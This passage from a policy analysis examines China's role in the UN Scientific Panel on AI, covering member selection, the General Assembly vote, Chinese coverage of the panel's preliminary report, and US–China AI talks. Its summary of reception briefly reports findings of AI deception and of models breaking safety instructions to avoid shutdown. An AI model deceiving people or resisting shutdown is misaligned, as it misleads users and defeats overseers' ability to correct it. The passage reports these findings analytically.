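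| Revision 2, 4 June | Secretary-General proposes, Assembly appoints | States' nominations get "due consideration" | None |
| Revision 3, 24 June | Same | Same | Two per nationality |
| Revision 4, 17 July | Same | No mention of states' nominations | Two per affiliation |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | Same | "Due consideration" again | Two per nationality or affiliation |

The bloc came closest to its aim in May, when the draft included a standing plenary of states that could comment on the panel's work. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that the June text gave far fewer details, and that text omitted the plenary. After that, the negotiators argued over a phrase about nominations and a cap on members.

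The cap probably mattered most to China and the United States. A panel chosen purely for expertise could easily have had five or ten members from each, but under the cap each got two of the 40 seats. It is unclear which delegations asked for it. A smaller country could have wanted to keep the two powers from dominating the panel, and either power could have wanted to limit the other's influence.

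The bloc did win some smaller points. As it had requested, the UN General Assembly asked for balanced geographic representation, required one of the two co-chairs to come from a developing country, and encouraged donors to make their contributions public. The Assembly did not adopt the bloc's proposals for fellowships or for new studies commissioned by the panel, whose mandate is to analyse existing research. Governments can question the co-chairs in the Assembly up to twice a year, but they have no vote on the findings.

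The resolution also sets no rules of procedure, which in the IPCC are decided by member states. Oweke wrote that governments could not agree on fuller terms for the UN panel and adopted a vague text out of "political expediency". The panel's members therefore had to work out their own methods. This may have given the Chinese members a little more influence than a seat normally carries, because they would help decide how the panel settles disagreements.

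The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. Iraq, speaking for the bloc, said it had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not compromised its core priorities, and Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States did not call for a vote on the panel, although at the same meeting it called for one on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against that text.

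### Beijing's own position

The statements of the Group of 77 and China are poor evidence of what Beijing wanted. Iraq delivered them for the whole bloc, and China may have pushed for a plenary of governments or just gone along with it. Beijing does not seem to have published its own position on who should choose the scientists.

China set out its views on the UN's role on 26 July 2025, nine days after the fourth revision, when its annual AI conference in Shanghai issued a plan for governing AI internationally. The foreign ministry put the full text on its website. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) calls for the UN to be "the main channel" and for states to support the "establishment and early operation" of the panel and the Global Dialogue. It does not mention independence, nominations or how the panel should work. It discusses risk assessment under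 a separate heading and gives the panel no part in it.

"Main channel" is a standard phrase in Chinese diplomacy. For Jiang and Jiang, a main channel brings scattered efforts together, aligns norms and secures public goods, with other actors' cooperation. This is looser than a demand that the UN control AI, which is how the phrase is easily read. They distinguish a main channel from an authority that can compel anyone, and they accept that no single body will have a monopoly on governing AI. This is an academic reading and not official doctrine, but it fits Beijing's behaviour, since China was also proposing its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

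Deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu linked these two projects in a speech in New York on 25 September. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, called the resolution "a significant step forward" and praised Guterres for his efforts. He said he hoped the new organisation and the Global Dialogue would reinforce each other. He proposed no link between the organisation and the scientific panel, so Beijing may see the Dialogue, where governments speak, as the more useful of the UN's two creations.

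Ma also urged countries to resist "the overstretching of the national security concept" and to prevent AI from becoming an instrument of hegemony. He named no country, but Chinese officials commonly use such language about American export controls. The action plan also called for fewer technology barriers. Supporting the UN therefore helps Beijing in its dispute with Washington as well as in its relations with developing countries. Most of those countries also want cheaper access to technology, and they have most of the votes at the UN.

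China repeated the message in a speech its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in May 2026. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, asked a group of friendly states to help "advance the Scientific Panel on AI" and the Dialogue. The group, which China and Zambia founded, works on building AI capacity. Fu also said AI should not become a game for rich countries.

Chinese officials have supported the UN panel more openly than they supported the Report. A deputy minister praised the resolution that created the panel, and the foreign ministry published a document that mentions the panel by name. But they did so before the panel had produced any findings.

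The American position had moved in the opposite direction. The United States sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, and China led the next one, on capacity-building, that July. In September 2025, according to Jiang and Jiang, White House science policy director Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States firmly opposed any attempt by international bodies to control or govern AI centrally.

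### How the UN chose the 40

Three UN bodies reviewed the more than 2,600 applications. Guterres then announced his list on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly voted on it eight days later. The bloc had kept a selection committee out of the resolution, but the three bodies, which member states did not elect, did much of what such a committee would have done.

The published selection criteria were expertise in AI or related fields, an interdisciplinary outlook, and balance between regions and between men and women. Guterres also had to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. The UN has not published its scores or its shortlist, so outsiders cannot find out why one applicant was chosen over another.

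The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists two members each from China, Germany and the United States, and one each from 34 other countries.

*UN Unveils 40 Candidates for the International Scientific Panel on AI*, by Yao, Xin and colleagues at Fudan (2026), took the list as a sign that developing countries were challenging the traditional dominance of European and North American institutions. That is true of the members' nationalities but much less so of their employers. The members from Senegal, Iran and Saint Kitts and Nevis work at American universities, and those from Egypt, Nigeria and Burkina Faso have professorships in Switzerland, Canada and Luxembourg. Ten of the 40 have their main careers at American universities or companies. Only the two Chinese members have a Chinese employer, and both work in China.

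### Haitao Song and Jian Wang

**Haitao Song** runs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which he set up in 2019 with support from Shanghai's city government and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. English-language reports often call him president or dean of the university. This is probably a translation error, because Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026) uses the same title and then describes a career spent at the institute. The institute is separate from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a founding member of CnAISDA.

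He works mostly on getting AI into industry. The university credits the institute with helping to start more than 20 technology companies, and Song with helping to draft over 100 standards. He co-leads a national working group on humanoid robot standards and leads China's side of a working group on computing and AI among the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. He also heads a centre in Shanghai that promotes industrial AI and works with more than 30 countries.

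His work on standards comes closest to safety. The centre has contributed to proposals for international safety requirements for humanoid robots. The requirements would address the risk of robots injuring people nearby, which is a real problem but very different from the loss of control over advanced AI that Zeng and Andrew Yao have warned about.

The university also praises Song for "advocating for Chinese perspectives" in international discussions of AI policy. Universities often describe their staff in patriotic terms, so the phrase may be weak evidence of how he behaves in meetings. But it fits poorly with his promise to the UN to take instructions from no government.

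**Jian Wang** founded Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing business of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and designed its architecture. Since July 2023 he has directed Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that the Zhejiang provincial government created with Zhejiang University and Alibaba. He holds one of the highest honours for an engineer in China, membership of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and in 2017 he set up a foundation for science and innovation.

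Wang is probably the better known of the two in the technology industry. Few other members have his experience of how companies build and run the data centres that large AI models depend on. His UN biography mentions no work on the risks of AI, though several other members' biographies do. These include the biographies of Qinghua Lu of Australia's national science agency, who has contributed to international AI safety efforts, and Maximilian Nickel of Meta, who leads research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

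Neither man is mainly an academic. The UN and the university describe them by the organisations, companies and standards they have built, and name no research papers. Both hold their main posts at Chinese public institutions, as Zeng does at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

US trade restrictions could not have disqualified either scientist, because the Assembly set no condition about export-control lists. The January 2025 rule that put Zhipu on the Entity List did not include Song's institute or Zhejiang Lab. The UN's announcements and the press reports of the appointments do not mention either institution being on a US list. This is weak evidence that neither is, because those accounts were brief and the US government keeps several lists.

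### Why not the Report's Chinese advisers?

The two members could have been Zeng, Yao or Ya-Qin Zhang, all of whom had advised on the Report and were better known abroad for work on AI safety. There are several possible reasons why they were not:

- **They may not have applied.** The UN has not published the names of unsuccessful candidates. Yao was about 80, and Zeng already had several international posts.
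- **The UN wanted new people.** None of the Advisory Body's 39 members is on the panel, so Zeng's absence follows a general pattern.
- **The panel has a wider subject.** It covers the opportunities of AI as well as its risks, and this makes people who have built companies and standards more relevant than they would be to the Report.
- **Beijing preferred Song and Wang.** If it nominated candidates, it may have picked people whose experience matches its emphasis on development and on sharing technology with poorer countries.

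The UN's wish for new people and the UN panel's wider subject would be enough to explain the choice without any intervention from Beijing. The evidence that Beijing's preference explains it is circumstantial, and a strong version of that claim is hard to square with Beijing's nomination of Zeng to the Report's panel despite his views on extinction risk.

If the UN panel debates whether humans could lose control of AI, no Chinese specialist in the subject will take part. Song and Wang may hold sensible views on it, but a Chinese official who wanted an expert opinion on that part of the report would probably not ask either of them first.

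### The vote of 12 February 2026

Guterres's list needed the Assembly's approval, normally a formality, but the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), 117 states voted in favour, two (the United States and Paraguay) voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. About 70 of the 193 member states did not vote. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

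The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, expressed a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted". She said that the panel and the Dialogue overstepped the UN's mandate, and urged the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes", and complained that the selection had not been transparent.

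Her complaint about transparency has some basis, because the UN has not explained its individual choices. Her claim about ceding authority is hard to sustain, because the panel can neither make rules nor recommend specific policies. She did not name China in the remarks that the UN and the Associated Press reported, though her reference to regimes that want "controlled surveillance societies" was presumably aimed at it. If Chinese influence was her worry, the panel's membership gives little support for it, since the panel has equal numbers of Chinese and American members and includes ten people with careers at American institutions.

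The two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, kept their seats after the vote. They were therefore helping to write an assessment that their government opposed, much like the American academics who had stayed with the Report.

China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Capacity-building means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use AI. The request was compatible with the panel's mandate, but a government was telling supposedly independent scientists what to put first just as they were appointed. Britain's representative also made requests, but about method. He asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement.

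Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), the bloc welcomed the list and regretted that anyone had called a vote. It no longer asked for a plenary of governments, but it asked that the panel's work help developing countries achieve technological autonomy and that cooperation include technology transfer, on which Chinese and developing-country interests coincide.

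Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one member, Andrei Neznamov. Its representative said Russia had nominated him and that his links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank, raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The UN's biography lists Neznamov as a managing director at Sberbank, responsible for "human-centric AI". The Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so a state that objected to one member could only abstain or reject all 40.

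Ukraine's argument could also apply to Song and Wang, since both run institutions that a Chinese government body helped to create, but nobody seems to have raised it against them. Ukraine described Neznamov as Russia's nominee. Nobody in the reported debate described Song or Wang as China's nominees, though Beijing may still have put them forward.

Chinese experts and media welcomed the appointments. Before the vote, Zhang Linghan, by then the dean of a school of AI and law, told China Daily that the panel would give policymakers an objective and rigorous evaluation of AI (Li, 2026, *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*). She also expected it to activate a coordinated response in a global AI crisis, a function the Assembly never gave it. Her endorsement is not neutral, because she had sat on the body that proposed the panel.

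### The two memberships compared

The counts for the Report come from its February 2026 edition, and those for the UN panel from the UN's list of members.

| | The Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| People from mainland Chinese institutions | 4 of over 100 | 2 of 40 |
| Names | Zeng (probably), Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Ng | Song, Wang |
| Main backgrounds | AI ethics and safety, computer science, AI in industry | Robotics and industrial AI, cloud computing |
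| Beijing's formal say | Fills one advisory seat | May suggest candidates; one vote on the whole list |
| Position of the US government | Did not nominate anyone | Voted against |
| People at American institutions | 9 of 33 writers and 7 of 24 senior advisers, all at universities | 10 of 40, four of them at companies |

Several current members of the UN panel besides Bengio have also worked on the Report. In the January 2025 edition, Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany and Teresa Ludermir of Brazil were senior advisers, Hoda Heidari was a writer, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee.

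None of the four mainland contributors to the Report joined the UN panel, and neither Song nor Wang has held a named role in any edition of the Report. India and Brazil each have someone who has taken part in both projects, but China does not. If the two bodies reached different conclusions about a risk, a Chinese official who wanted to know why would have to ask two separate groups of people.

This may matter less than it seems to, since six Chinese scientists now have experience of an international assessment instead of four, and some of them presumably know each other. But the people with the closest ties to Bengio all worked on the Report. Song and Wang do not appear to have had close ties to him before the panel first met on 3 March 2026. The UN's list shows no office for either of them, so they started as ordinary members, like the 36 others who were not co-chairs.

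## July to December 2026: the UN panel's first report and the US–China dialogue

The UN Scientific Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its members first met. Until then, Chinese officials could only praise the panel's creation. Now they could accept, ignore or dispute its findings, some of which were awkward for Beijing. Later in the year, the American and Chinese governments opened their own dialogue on AI risks. Neither the panel nor the International AI Safety Report has had a visible part in it.

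### What the panel wrote about China

China appears in the preliminary report mainly as the smaller of two dominant powers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. China therefore produced about 60% as many models as the United States with about a fifth of the computing power. The comparison is rough, because a count of notable models does not measure how good they are. The report's computing figures also cover only the 500 largest known clusters, grouped by location, so China's share excludes chips its companies rent in South-East Asia.

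The members named three companies that each hold at least 80% of the world market at one step of the chip supply chain. ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures the chips, and Nvidia designs them. US export controls work largely because these steps have so few suppliers, but the main text never names the controls. The members came closest when they wrote that better access to computing power would reduce "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support". That phrase could describe Washington's power over China, but also Chinese suppliers' power over countries such as Kenya.

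The January 2025 edition of the Report had also left the controls out of its section on the gap between countries. Two largely separate teams made the same omission, so the reason is probably general rather than an objection from one Chinese or American member. Both bodies avoid recommending policy, and the controls are an ongoing dispute between two of the governments they write for.

The panel placed ASML in "Europe" and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, in "East Asia". UN documents avoid listing Taiwan as a country, so the wording is not a sign of Chinese influence on the panel, though Beijing would have objected to such a listing.

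The passage most favourable to China is a box on open-source AI. It traces open models from BLOOM, which an international consortium released in 2022, through Meta's Llama to a "powerful impetus" from Chinese developers. It names Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Elsewhere the members listed advantages of open weights that matter to poorer countries: sensitive data can stay at home, and a foreign producer cannot revoke access. But they rated a developer's ability to prevent misuse of an open-weight model as "almost none".

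Other findings suit Beijing less well. The members cited a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably. They warned that AI lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations, and that a concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture". These passages name no government, but they are evidence against the American fear, voiced at the UN in February, that authoritarian regimes might influence the panel. Song and Wang either did not object to them or objected without success.

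### Looking for Song and Wang in the text

The panel does not credit sections of its report to individuals, and it names Song and Wang only in the list of members. Readers have to estimate their influence from the report's content, which is weak evidence.

Any of the 40 members could have written the sentence about Qwen, since a history of open models would have been poor without it. Wang could also have suggested it, as Qwen comes from Alibaba's cloud business, which he founded. The report mentions robotics, the subject closest to Song's work, only in passing.

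Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member who works for Sberbank, may have influenced the report more visibly than the Chinese members did. The report lists the bank's GigaChat among open-weight projects. It also gives test results for a health assistant built on GigaChat, without naming the bank in the text. GigaChat is much less prominent than Qwen, so these passages look more like one member's contribution than a mention of Qwen would, though nobody seems to have confirmed this. Little in the report looks distinctively Chinese in the same way.

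The work of the Report's Chinese contributors reached the UN text indirectly, through citations. The panel cited an index of countries' AI governance by Zeng and colleagues when it discussed how rarely governance instruments include any measurement of their own effects. It also cited the 2026 edition of the Report at least seven times, including for the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. An official in Beijing who relied on the UN report would therefore be relying partly on the Report, perhaps without knowing it.

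### The Chinese reception

State media covered the preliminary report at once. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) is dated 1 July, and China Daily republished the text. The longest Chinese response is probably Fudan University's 6 July commentary, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), which goes through the document chapter by chapter.

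| In the preliminary report | Xinhua | Fudan University |
|---|---|---|
| The US has about three-quarters of leading computing power | Left out | Included |
| China has 15% | Left out | Left out |
| The US produced 59 notable models in 2025 | Left out | Included |
| China produced 35 | Left out | Left out |
| Qwen and DeepSeek helped to drive open models | Left out | Included |
| AI systems can deceive people | Included, in a quotation from Bengio | Included, in softer words |
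| State media control may shape AI outputs; AI aids surveillance | Left out | Left out |
| Song and Wang are members | Left out | Included |

Both Chinese accounts mentioned deceptive AI behaviour. Xinhua quoted Bengio on the "growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior" and on the possibility that AI could cause catastrophic harm by itself. Fudan University listed "the potential for deceptive behavior by models" among the difficulties of testing. Its wording is milder than the original, in which the members wrote that people increasingly observe deception in practice. Neither account mentioned the laboratory cases in which models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

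The omissions that look deliberate concern China. Fudan's commentary gives the American figures without the Chinese ones, which makes concentration look like an American problem. Western coverage gave both countries' figures, as did UN News (2026). The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) added them to reach about 90% and called concentration the panel's "central worry". The Fudan commentary also leaves out surveillance and state control of the media, although it covers privacy, disinformation and the rights of children. Xinhua's article is weaker evidence of deliberate omission, because it was a short news item that gave no figures for any country.

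Fudan's commentary also claims that the presence of Wang and Song "makes this assessment more comprehensive from a Global South perspective". This is the closest a Chinese author has come so far to citing Chinese participation as a reason to value either body's work. The claim concerns the UN panel's report in general and does not defend any particular finding. It also fits poorly with that report's description of China as one of the two countries that everyone else depends on. No comparable claim is known about the International AI Safety Report.

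Xinhua did not mention the two Chinese members. State media probably covered the panel's report because it came from the UN, and would probably have covered it even if the panel had no Chinese members. The difference in attention between the two bodies is smaller among academics, since Fudan scholars had also commented on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report a few months earlier.

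Chinese officials face the same language obstacle with the UN text as with the Report. The UN's page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offers the full text in English and French but only the executive summary in Chinese. This works against Beijing, because the summary includes the line about authoritarian capture but not the praise for Chinese open models.

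### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The panel wrote the preliminary report for the first Global Dialogue, which the UN scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. The UN timed the Dialogue to coincide with the AI for Good summit and the forum of the World Summit on the Information Society. The panel was due to present its findings to government representatives in person.

Xinhua published its article before the Dialogue, and Fudan published its commentary on the opening day, so neither could report how governments responded there. Neither quotes a Chinese official on the findings, so they are not evidence that Chinese officials accepted them.

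China had asked the panel in February to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and the panel gave it a lot of space. The panel argued that the AI divide concerns both a country's access to AI and its capacity to influence how others develop it. It wrote that regional safety institutes and shared financing, including a Global Fund on AI that Guterres had proposed, might help. China cannot take much credit for this emphasis, because the Assembly's resolution also called for it and most developing countries wanted it.

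The panel also told governments that it would take account of the Dialogue's outcomes and "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". This offer may matter more to Beijing than having two members on the panel, because China can raise a subject openly in the Dialogue, with the support of the Group of 77, without any member breaking a promise of independence. The risk is that governments use such requests to fill the panel's timetable with subjects they find comfortable.

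Tech Policy Press's *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* described a tension between the panel's findings on the concentration of power and the UN's wider work on AI governance, which might not reduce that concentration.

The panel has planned shorter briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. In September it published a further report on AI agents and the loss of human control. Neither Song nor Wang specializes in these subjects.

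### Donors and conflicts of interest

China is not among the donors that the panel's secretariat thanked in July, which were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, although Beijing had urged states in 2025 to support the panel's "early operation". The list covers only the first months, and almost every other government is missing from it too, so it shows at most that Beijing's support was political and not financial.

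Fudan University's commentary noted that developed countries and a few foundations still fund many of the mechanisms meant to serve the Global South. It welcomed this funding as a realistic form of cooperation between North and South, but said it must not bring only "the input of agendas". It did not mention that China had given no money.

In September, the British outlet Byline Times made a more serious criticism, accusing the panel of close ties to donors who had financed companies that it assesses. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, identified the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" after the investigation. The story strengthens the earlier complaint by Tucker and colleagues about missing declarations of interest.

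A conflict of interest does not show that anyone changed a finding. The preliminary report is fairly critical of the leading companies. The members wrote that these companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own safety, and that assurance of safety depends mostly on "developer goodwill". A panel that wanted to please the companies' funders would probably have omitted this. But readers cannot check what the members chose to leave out.

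Chinese officials, who have long complained that rich countries dominate AI governance, could use the accusation about the panel's American ties to dismiss findings they dislike. But China also calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, and attacking the panel's independence would weaken that case. Wang's past at Alibaba would invite similar questions, since the panel praised one of the company's models.

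### The AI dialogue between the two governments

The United States and China began talking about AI within their trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the talks on 21 September, before Xi's state visit to Washington. Three days later, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson, He Yadong, called them the "first dialogue" on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024.

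Trump and Xi then made the arrangement more formal, and the two sides announced it on 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported an agreement on two things:

- a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November
- a communication channel for incidents involving AI

The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's account still used "artificial intelligence".

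Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave more detail about the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also said the Shenzhen summit later that month would advance the dialogue.

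His list includes incident reporting, which Bucknall and colleagues rated among the easier subjects for rivals to cooperate on, and evaluations, which they rated among the harder ones. "Best practices" could mean general advice or the techniques themselves, and the two governments would probably find it much easier to agree on general advice.

The US published its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, but Beijing did not withdraw from the talks on AI. Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's official account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to Head Topics' *Trump and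 Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, so Beijing seems to have deliberately kept the two subjects separate.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether the round planned for November took place as a separate meeting. According to the newspaper's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce was due to run until 10 January 2027. Because the AI talks began as part of the trade negotiations, a breakdown over trade might end them too.

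Neither government is known to have linked the dialogue to the Report or the UN panel. Xinhua's summary of the agreement mentions neither, nor do the reported remarks of Bessent and Xi. Washington would have found either reference awkward, since it had declined to back the Report's 2026 edition and had voted against the panel. Trump also told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Beijing had no such reason to avoid the UN panel. It may have wanted to avoid complicating a deal with Washington, or it may not have thought a review of published research relevant to talks about incidents and testing.

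The Report's Chinese contributors could still be useful to the dialogue. Beijing could ask Zeng, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, whose institutions belong to CnAISDA, for technical advice on testing models. They know how foreign researchers describe AI risks, partly from working on the Report. It is not publicly known whether officials have asked any of them for advice on the talks.
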